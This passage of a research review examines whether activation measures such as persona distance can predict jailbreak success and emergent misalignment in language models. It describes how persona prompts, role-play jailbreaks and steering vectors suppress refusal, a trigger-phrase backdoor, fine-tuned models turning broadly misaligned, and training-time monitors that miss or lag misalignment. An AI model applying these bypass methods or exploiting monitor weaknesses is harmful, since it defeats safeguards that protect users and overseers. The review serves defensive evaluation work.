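Distance and harm could be correlated without one causing the other. For example, dramatic roles might produce both unusual activations and harmful answers for separate reasons. Lu and colleagues tested for this by intervening on the Assistant Axis while models responded to persona-based jailbreaks.

The experiment used 1,100 combinations of a system prompt and a question, sampled from a published collection covering 44 kinds of harm. The system prompts assigned characters likely to comply, such as an experienced hacker or a tax evader. These jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the model's activations towards the assistant persona made harmful answers much less common. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer,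 so counting only refusals would have missed most of the improvement. Steering away from the assistant persona increased the rate of harmful answers only slightly.

Constant steering also pushes on answers that were fine already, so the researchers developed a conditional version called activation capping. For an activation *h*, an Assistant Axis *v* scaled to length 1 and a threshold *τ*, it applies

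*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose the threshold is 5. If the projection *h*·*v* is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of *v* and raises the projection to 5. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of projections over a large set of answers in and out of character, which is close to the default assistant's average projection.

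Capping activations along the Assistant Axis at several neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The true benefit may be a little smaller, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best. Capping along the first principal component of persona space, a similar direction, worked less well.

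This is good evidence that position on the axis affects what the model does, but it also shows that something else in the prompts produces harmful answers. Even with the model moved back towards the assistant, a 60% cut from a starting rate between 65.3% and 88.5% would leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful, far more than the questions elicit without a jailbreak.

The experiment supports prediction only indirectly. It shows what happens when the projection is changed, but prediction depends on how much the projection varies between prompts. If every jailbreak in the collection moved the model equally far from the assistant, capping would work just as well, but the projection would be useless for ranking the jailbreaks by danger. The wide gap between the jailbreaks and the plain questions is also a weak test of prediction, because most people could tell the two apart by reading them.

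It would help to know which jailbreaks still worked after capping. If most were prompts that left the model near the assistant persona even without capping, the axis would also fail to predict them. If they were spread evenly along the axis, the remaining harm might come from directions that similarity to a harmful reference persona could detect.

### Similarity among jailbreaks

Whether one harmful reference could cover many kinds of prompt depends on how similar the prompts' activations are. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared very different kinds of jailbreak. Some assign the model a character, such as an evil confidant or an amoral chatbot called AIM. Others ask for the answer as a poem or add a string of apparent nonsense to the request.

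For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers took the activation at the last token of a request with the jailbreak, subtracted the activation for the same request without it, and averaged the differences. They took these measurements before the model had written anything, which is earlier than Lu and colleagues did. In the middle layers of four older open models, the vectors for different jailbreaks had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to the rest. One represented happiness, and the other came from translating requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak.

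Because of this similarity, subtracting one jailbreak's vector from the activations can also block other kinds of jailbreak. Ball and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks that had all succeeded, so the harmful rate started at 100%. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting the AIM vector reduced the average harmful rate across all kinds to 3.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced it only to 66%. On Qwen1.5 14B the figures were 0% and 61%. AIM is a role-play prompt, but its vector also blocked jailbreaks that involve no role-play. This suggests that a reference built from one harmful character might detect unsafe prompts that look quite different. It isn't guaranteed to, because classifiers trained on activations from one type of attack can still fail on another.

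The researchers also tested whether jailbreaks that caused larger internal changes succeeded more often, and the results were less encouraging for prediction. They built a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much each jailbreak reduced a request's similarity to it. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks reduced this similarity, but the ones that reduced it most were not the most successful. The poem jailbreak caused one of the largest reductions, yet it worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, the evil confidant jailbreak caused a smaller reduction and worked about 96% of the time.

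Two features of this comparison would have made a real relationship hard to see. It includes only jailbreaks that worked reasonably well on most of the models, and leaving out the failures usually weakens a correlation. Ball and colleagues also averaged the reductions over successful attempts only, so the figures don't show whether failed attempts had smaller reductions.

The high cosines between jailbreak vectors have a similar limitation, because the researchers built the vectors almost entirely from jailbreaks that worked. Some of the similarity may come from features unrelated to danger, such as length. Most jailbreaks make a request much longer, but translating it into Italian does not. A set of long, elaborate prompts that fail would be a better control. Ball and colleagues recorded success rates for 26 kinds of jailbreak, including many that rarely worked on at least one model, so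 they could build a vector for every kind and check whether similarity to AIM distinguishes the ones that work.

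## Why similar vectors can go with different behaviour

Two prompts can produce similar activations in the middle of the network and still lead to different answers, because later layers can amplify a small difference or cancel a large one. This is a problem for persona distance, which assumes that similar activations lead to similar answers. The best evidence on this concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the refusal direction and reported that adding it to the activations for a harmless request makes a model refuse. If harmful personas worked by pushing activations the opposite way, a tester could spot them by their cosine with this direction.

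### A persona direction that blocks refusal

Zhong and Li found that the cosine between a persona vector and the refusal direction can be small even when adding the persona vector almost eliminates refusal. They built their compliant persona vector from two sets of eight instructions, one telling the model to answer every question fully, like a textbook, and the other telling it to be evasive. At layer 20, the vector's cosine with the refusal direction was −0.180 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.279 in Qwen2.5-7B. With the vector added, Llama refused almost no harmful requests, though many of its answers were degenerate.

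To check that this direction was responsible, they removed it again by projection. For an activation *h* and a persona direction *v* scaled to length 1, the operation is

*h* ← *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

If the persona direction *v* is (0, 1), removing the part of (3, 5) along *v* leaves (3, 0), the part perpendicular to *v*. The control experiment removed the part along a random direction instead.

| Condition | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
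|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The results at layers 18 and 20 were almost certain in advance, because removing the direction at layer 18 is too early to affect a vector added at layer 20, and removing it at layer 20 cancels the vector immediately. The layer 22 result is more informative because two more layers had processed the steered activations by then. Removing the persona direction there still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction restored almost none. Removing the persona direction at layer 24 was less effective, probably because the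 persona's influence had spread to other directions.

The random control is fairly easy to beat, because any activation has only a very small component along a random direction in thousands of dimensions. Removing a different persona's direction would have been a harder test.

Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction back to the steered Llama. Adding it at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 2.6%, but adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and at layers 22 and 24 together to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal and that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. The addition at layer 14 may have failed for other reasons, since it also produced strange output.

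Role-play prompts seem to have a similar effect without any steering. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studied prompts that overturned a refusal in three model families. Activations for harmful and harmless requests still differed at the request tokens, but the difference weakened at the tokens where the answer begins. A score taken at the request could therefore miss the change, while one taken at the last prompt token might detect it.

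### How a small cosine can have a large effect

A cosine compares two directions at one layer and leaves out what later layers compute from them. Suppose that *r* is an activation's projection onto the refusal direction, *p* is its projection onto a persona direction, and a later layer computes

refusal strength = *r* × (1 − *p*)

Even if the two directions are perpendicular, so that the cosine between them is zero, the persona can switch refusal off completely. For example, when *r* = 4 and *p* = 0, the refusal strength is 4. Adding one unit of the persona direction leaves *r* at 4 but reduces the refusal strength to 0. Zhong and Li's results are consistent with a gate of this kind, though they identified only the direction, not the computation behind it.

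*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a second direction that controls refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction. Removing one direction can't change an activation's projection onto the other at the same layer, but in later layers, removing either direction also weakened the other. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

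*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows that in a linear model, changing one of several nearly perpendicular features (those with small cosines between them) distorts the output only a little. Language models aren't linear, so a small cosine is at best weak evidence that a persona won't affect refusal.

It is also unclear which refusal direction to use. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two in Gemma-2-9B, about 75 degrees apart. Removing one mainly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and removing the other mainly reduced refusals of requests about the model itself.

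Even the sign of the cosine can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a model's activations. In transformers, this direction pointed partly towards refusal (a positive cosine), yet role-play attacks succeeded 86.0% of the time on one of them, Mistral-7B.

### Twenty-five personas, imposed in three ways

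The same persona can also be safe or dangerous depending on how the experimenter imposes it. Li and colleagues designed their 25 personas around the Big Five personality traits. Ten have a single trait set high or low, ten combine several traits, four represent narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and a mixture of them, and one is a neutral baseline. The researchers imposed them with a system prompt of about 50 words, with the same prompt plus five harmless example dialogues, or by steering with a vector for each trait. These are the average attack success rates, leaving out the baseline:

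| Model | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering is by far the most dangerous method on Llama, while system prompts are the most dangerous on the other three models. Someone who tested Llama only with prompts would miss its main weakness.

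Only the danger rankings for system prompts carried over from one model to another, with rank correlations of 0.96 between the two Qwen models and 0.71 to 0.76 between model families.

The rankings did not carry over under steering. Llama's rates ranged from 8.7% for the anxious persona to 81.8% for the conscientious and agreeable one, which had been among the safest under a system prompt. This reversal appeared in all eight categories of harmful request. Gemma's steered rates were all between 9.5% and 11.7%, so its personas barely differed. The paper's summary of statistical tests lists a rank correlation of 0.70 between steered Llama and steered Gemma, but the paper's figures for individual personas give only about 0.24.

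Li and colleagues also tested ten of the personas on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. With prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave unsafe answers 17.9% of the time and QwQ-32B 15.2%, so reasoning before answering did not fully prevent unsafe answers in either model. Under steering, the conscientious and agreeable persona again led to the most unsafe answers on the DeepSeek model, at 60.0%, compared with 9.4% for the careless one. QwQ averaged 9.3%, with little difference between personas. These steering tests used four times the usual strength, but in a smaller test at the usual strength, the DeepSeek model still gave more unsafe answers with the conscientious and agreeable persona (51.2%) than with the careless one (33.8%).

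### Strength, direction and refusal

A badly chosen steering strength doesn't explain the 81.8%. Li and colleagues tested on Llama whether steering imposed personas more strongly than system prompts did. They had another model rate how clearly several personas came through in answers to 50 everyday prompts. The steering strength that best matched the system prompts was the one they had already used.

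They also varied the steering strength for five personas. At a quarter of the usual strength, steering produced fewer unsafe answers than system prompts did, and the personas' order by unsafe answers was nearly the reverse of their order under system prompts (rank correlation −0.90). With five personas, a reversal at least this strong would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. Across all 24 steered personas, the correlation was −0.37, so the reversal holds for some personas but is far from general.

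A third control, meant to contain no persona, replaced the persona's example dialogues with neutral ones. The attack success rate was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% for the plain baseline, which suggests that harmless examples make the model a little safer. But the rate was 9.1% for the careless persona's version of this control and 0.6% for the kind persona's. A prompt without a persona shouldn't produce such a difference, so traces of the personas may have remained.

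Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on refusal. In Llama, the average cosine between each trait's vector and the refusal direction was −0.164 for conscientiousness, −0.105 for agreeableness, −0.090 for openness, −0.025 for extraversion and +0.079 for neuroticism. The more a persona's vector points away from refusal, the more dangerous the persona should be. This prediction covers all ten single-trait personas, because reversing a vector reverses the sign of its cosine.

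The prediction has a rank correlation of about 0.86 with the published attack success rates under steering, but about −0.84 with those under system prompts. Both figures are uncertain because the ten predictions come from only five vectors. Even so, validating the score by steering would clearly have been misleading for system prompts.

Combinations of traits are a problem for the explanation even under steering. The "reckless antagonist" persona is low in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, so its steering vector is the exact opposite of the one for the conscientious and agreeable persona. Its vector points towards refusal, so this persona should be among the safest, but Llama gave unsafe answers 73.0% of the time when steered with it. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two opposite vectors also had similar effects, with unsafe answer rates of 25.0% and 23.5% against an average of 9.4%.

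Perhaps a large enough push in either direction disrupts refusal in these models. None of the three controls used a random vector, which would have tested this idea. Li and colleagues acknowledge that combinations behave nonlinearly. They also tested only extreme personalities in single-turn conversations.

### Why steering cannot validate a score for prompts

Part of the problem is that prompts and steering produce different activations. The cosine similarity between them averages about 0.5 over layers 8 to 24, well below the similarity between the two kinds of prompt. The values of 0.11 to 0.20 at layers 21 to 23 are the lowest, so they overstate the difference. The measurements also cover only three personas besides the baseline, and the steering appears to have been four times the usual strength, which would exaggerate the gap.

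Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under assumptions they consider practical, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces the internal state created by steering. A prompt could still come close enough to produce the same behaviour, so the theorem doesn't make steering irrelevant, but it does support their warning against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect.

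Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but a prompt's effect varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts change activations, and that adjusting the strength for each token made steering work better. The mismatch may be worse for whole characters, which role prompts usually describe, than for single traits. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits but 67.1 for character archetypes, while prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9 and 88.7.

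Steering can also weaken safety when its purpose is harmless. *Steering Externalities* (2026) built compliance vectors from harmless instructions, and every model steered with them became more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links such effects to interference with refusal, but removing the refusal component from the vectors did not fully restore safety. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction would therefore miss some of the risk, even in a steered model.

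### Different vectors with the same effect

Research on sycophancy gives another example of cosine similarity revealing little about behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared a vector built to control sycophancy with vectors for three general roles: a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. They made the sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The role vectors came from the library released by Lu and colleagues and were built without sycophancy data.

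The test had 300 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. For each question, the researchers computed

sycophancy score = log *P*(agreeing answer) − log *P*(other answer)

On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in this score on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B, even though their cosines with that vector were all between −0.17 and 0.17. On Gemma, the signs of the cosines didn't predict the direction of the effect either. The purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy and the three role vectors' cosines with it were zero or above, yet steering towards the roles reduced sycophancy.

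The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result. Ten random vectors changed Gemma's score by −0.15 on average, while the three roles changed it by −0.52 to −0.71. On Qwen, random vectors changed the score by −0.76 on average, and their effects varied so much that the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Part of the 98% may come from Qwen's sensitivity to any vector of that size.

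In the same study, similar vectors had different effects. On Gemma, the judge's vector has a cosine of 0.65 with a peacekeeper's, higher than with the sceptic's or the devil's advocate's. At the same steering strength, the judge's vector lowered the sycophancy score by 0.56 and the peacekeeper's by only 0.05. *PERSONA* reports that vectors for nervousness and carelessness have a cosine of 0.60, but steering with the nervousness vector mainly makes the model more nervous. These pairs are a harder problem than the angel and the demon, because measuring similarity to a particular persona is supposed to separate characters that are equally far from the assistant, but the vectors in these pairs are similar to each other.

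Simple algebra explains how different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small push *v* at one layer changes the model's output by approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. If another vector *u* has no effect on the output, so that *Ju* = 0, then

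*J*(*v* + *u*) = *Jv*

and the vectors *v* and *v* + *u* have the same effect. If *u* is perpendicular to *v* and three times as long, the cosine between *v* and *v* + *u* is only 0.32. In the same way, a prompt could match the harmful reference in everything that affects the answers and still look distant from it.

Their experiments support this less strongly than the algebra does. They compared pairs of vectors with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 and found little difference in their effects, but two vectors that both do very little would also show little difference. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides better evidence, because its vectors clearly changed whether the model refused. Vectors from three methods had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet the connections they worked through inside the model overlapped by about 90%.

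### Prediction within one model and one kind of prompt

Persona distance could still predict harmful answers under narrower conditions. A score can predict harm without measuring its cause, as long as the score and the harm have a stable relationship. Using the same model, layer, prompt style and harmful requests throughout a test holds constant much of what could disturb that relationship. In the gate example, using the same requests under every system prompt would keep *r* roughly constant, so *p* alone would predict refusal well.

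Prompts also move activations less than steering does. Li and colleagues found that steering moved them three to five times as far from the baseline. The later layers should behave more like a linear function over short distances, so a score that fails across large interventions could still rank similar prompts correctly.

Personas also differ in danger consistently, so there is a pattern to predict. On Llama, the danger rankings for system prompts with and without examples have a rank correlation of 0.85. With system prompts alone, the variance between personas was about 80 times the variance between repeated runs. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that vector geometry can be informative. They used it to make predictions for left-out traits from a set of 32, and got rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.61. But they were screening traits, not system prompts, and they recommend using geometry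 only to confirm the results of a screen that elicits the trait directly.

The narcissist and Machiavellian personas that Li and colleagues tested would make a good test case. They have identical Big Five profiles, so steering gave the same rate for both on Llama, 59.8%. Their system prompts differ, and with those prompts Llama's rates were 35.0% for the narcissist and 23.5% for the Machiavellian. On Gemma the order was reversed, with 39.9% for the narcissist and 51.3% for the Machiavellian. Trait profiles can't separate the two, and Llama's ranking would be wrong on Gemma, but a persona distance computed from each model's own activations could in principle rank them correctly on both models.

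## Predicting misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model dangerous even if nobody changes its prompts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In a control experiment described by Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The code alone therefore can't be the cause. One explanation is that the first dataset taught the model what kind of character would write such answers.

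The misaligned GPT-4o still answered most questions normally. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. A forecaster therefore has to predict both which fine-tuned models will misbehave and which prompts will make them do it, and a score that is useful for predicting one can be useless for predicting the other.

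Suppose a tester projects activations onto a harmful persona vector for several models and many prompts. The projection for model *m* on prompt *p* splits into four parts:

projection(*m*, *p*) = overall mean + model effect(*m*) + prompt effect(*p*) + interaction(*m*, *p*)

Averaging over prompts isolates the model effect. That effect can show that a model has changed, but not which prompts are dangerous for it. Comparing prompts within one model cancels the model effect. The interaction is large when a particular fine-tune changes the model's response to some prompts much more than to others.

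### Comparing a model before and after training

To find out what narrow training had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks an activation *h* into a weighted sum of directions:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

For any one token, nearly all the weights are zero. Each direction, or feature, therefore tends to represent something specific enough for a person to interpret. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations. They then compared the original model with fine-tuned versions in four steps:

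1. Run both models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and average each feature's weight.
2. Sort the features by how much their averages rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each feature. Keep those that cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the fine-tuned ones.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

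Ten features remained. The one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. It was also strongly active on jailbreak prompts with instructions to adopt a persona. Several of the others represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

To build a persona vector, an experimenter first chooses a trait, whereas this method finds what changed in the model and only then names it. Both can measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model towards a harmful character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that Runjin Chen and colleagues had already found that how far a model moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it then showed the trait.

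Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and on secure and insecure code. The toxic persona feature's average activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, so the increase separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

However, the researchers chose the feature partly by how much it rose on average in nine misaligned models, and then included those nine when testing how well it separated misaligned models from others. Among 2.1 million features, some could separate a few dozen models by luck. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same features ranked highest when any single misaligned model was used, and steering with them changed behaviour. But the perfect score probably overstates how well the feature would do on new models, because the test included models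 used to select it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with a better control. Each misaligned model was compared with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, so changes that came only from training on medicine or law would cancel out. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation still rose, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity fell.

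They also found that how much a feature rose did not correlate with its effect under steering. Most of the 200 features that rose the most had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading feature descriptions, and only 20% of these caused misalignment. A large change in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence of danger unless the tester knows what the direction does.

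A method can correctly flag a model as misaligned without predicting how it will misbehave. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering it with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and found that fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the standard eight questions can misbehave in different ways.

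### How early is an early warning?

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and when 75% was bad for code.

A small, informal experiment posted on a forum found a similar gap in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. When 5% of the training data was bad medical advice, the activations shifted 28% as far from those of a cleanly trained model as when all of it was. Judges flagged few answers until the share of bad advice reached 50%, even on questions optimised to expose the problem.

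These comparisons favour the activations because an activation can register a tiny change, while a misalignment rate counts only answers bad enough to cross a threshold. Nadaf uses a behavioural measure with no such threshold, the log probability of a prewritten misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer. This measure can rise long before the model writes anything objectionable, and it needs only the model's output probabilities. Neither study of mixed data compared its activations with a measure like this.

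The forum experiment also lacks a false-alarm rate. Two models trained on different samples of good advice would differ somewhat too, and without knowing how much, it is hard to interpret the 28%.

The warning is "early" only because it appears at a lower proportion of bad data. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the model with 5% bad data may never misbehave, so the rise in its toxic persona feature could be a false alarm. However, one result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the rise reflects a real problem. The feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests, so the feature had detected a problem that the main test missed.

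**Monitoring during training.** Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether activations can be used to warn of emergent misalignment while a single model is still training. They built vectors for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from each model before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current version, or checkpoint, and averaged the activations at the last prompt token. The monitor's input was how far this average had moved along each of the seven vectors.

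For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained a predictor on four datasets and tested it on three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The table compares the main monitor with simpler ones:

| What the monitor reads | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
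|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait vectors | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total movement in any direction | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 0.763 | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The "evil" vector is the closest of these to persona distance. It missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones, and it had a lower AUROC than total movement, which ignores direction. Much of the signal therefore seems to be just that harmful fine-tuning changed these models a lot.

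The direction in which fine-tuning moves a model adds some information beyond how far it moves. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

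The main test used 468 checkpoints from only 36 training runs, so it was easier than one might expect from its size. One of the three test datasets never made any model dangerous, and it supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 were harder cases because they came from runs that later became dangerous. All five of the monitor's false alarms were among these 95, a false positive rate of about 5%, which is still low.

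The monitor gave little advance notice. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, since it uses little compute. But they did not compare it with a small behavioural test, such as 20 sampled answers per checkpoint, so it is unclear how much the monitor would improve on one.

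The predictor also needs recalibration when the setting changes. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unadjusted to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16.4% of them after being refitted on that model's own training runs. It also failed, even after refitting, on models that were already misaligned before the monitored training began. Someone who downloads a model of unknown history could face this problem.

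### Which prompts become dangerous

These monitors all average over prompts, so they can't identify which prompts a changed model will fail on. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* shows how much this limitation can matter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on text in which an "evil" assistant answers ordinary questions about subjects such as health and careers. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmful requests, framed to match the evil character. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful content.

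| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 81% |

Because the prompts were identical, a persona distance computed once on the original model would be the same in both columns and could not predict both results. After each fine-tune, a developer therefore has to run the prompts through the new model and remeasure the distances.

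The same paper shows why an average can hide the danger. Another experiment trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts containing a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to prompts without it. The resulting evil-character models refused 95% to 97% of requests when the trigger was absent, but attacks that combined the trigger with a matching persona prompt succeeded 89% to 95% of the time. In the equation above, the interaction is large while the model effect may be close to zero.

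The paper's projections onto the evil vector came from the model's answers, so they don't show that persona distance would have identified the dangerous prompts beforehand. The successful prompts also used the persona framing and the failed ones didn't, so the framing alone could explain part of the difference in projections. About 19% of persona-framed attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen model failed. Comparing their projections with those of the successful persona-framed attacks would hold the framing constant, and measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, would make the result a prediction.

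Ordinary safety work can produce the same pattern by accident. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a 2026 study in which Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including diluting the bad data with good data and adding a round of harmless fine-tuning. After the remedies, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training data.

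**Distance from the training data.** If danger concentrates near the training data, a tester might be able to find the dangerous prompts by measuring how close they are to it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did this with the original model's activations, before any harmful fine-tuning. They averaged the activations over the training prompts to get a centre *c* and scored each test prompt, with activation *x*, by

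distance = 1 − cos(*x*, *c*)

The experiment used 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and six models fine-tuned on various harmful datasets, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. A judge rated how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew answers rated more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and rating. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the prompts near the training data were not already much more dangerous than the others.

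This result is the best evidence in this report that activations can forecast which prompts will elicit misbehaviour after fine-tuning. It is consistent with the need to remeasure persona distances, because the reference *c*, unlike a fixed villain vector from the original model, already contains information about the coming fine-tune.

Distance predicts the response to a single prompt much less well than a correlation of −0.73 would imply. Li, Dai and colleagues grouped the prompts by distance, with up to 20 per group, and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. The ordinary correlation between group averages was −0.72. If answers vary linearly with distance, plus independent noise, the corresponding correlation for individual prompts is only about −0.22. The researchers also reported results from the best layer for each combination,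 although the pattern appeared at many layers.

Some of the relationship may come from the type of question. For the three datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and they also give a model more room to say something evil. This can't explain the results for insecure code, where the researchers found no such tendency.

Distance was worse at predicting the effects of small changes in wording. Appending random tokens to the eight standard questions greatly changed how evil the answers were, but distance barely predicted the changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned model's scored answers did better, at 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting it requires sampling and judging hundreds of answers from that model, so it can't predict misbehaviour before fine-tuning.

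Li, Dai and colleagues also tested models that had no harmful fine-tuning but had a system prompt telling them to be evil. For these models, distance from the insecure-code data had no consistent relationship with evil answers, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. The result does show that the two kinds of model fail on different prompts, but there was little reason to expect an evil character to behave worse on questions that resemble coding exercises. Testing the persona account would mean measuring distance from an evil persona in the fine-tuned models, which the researchers didn't do.

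Nadaf used gradients instead of persona distances to predict which prompts fine-tuning would affect. Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, he computed how the first training step would alter the model's preference for a misaligned answer to each of many unrelated prompts. These estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes after training. They worked about as well for the harmless security-course version of the data, so they mostly identify prompts on which the model's preferences change easily, whatever the training. A tester who has the training data could still try this method.

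### Does the reference persona move?

Remeasuring the prompts may not be enough, because fine-tuning can also change the activations of the harmful reference persona. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. They had four model families play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

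The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente found that the repeatability of each character's answers fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training and 60% after secure-code training, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. This makes any forecast harder, since the same persona may behave differently each time the tester samples it.

To look for a matching change inside Qwen3-235B, they recorded its activations under 1,000 character prompts and computed the participation ratio,

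PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

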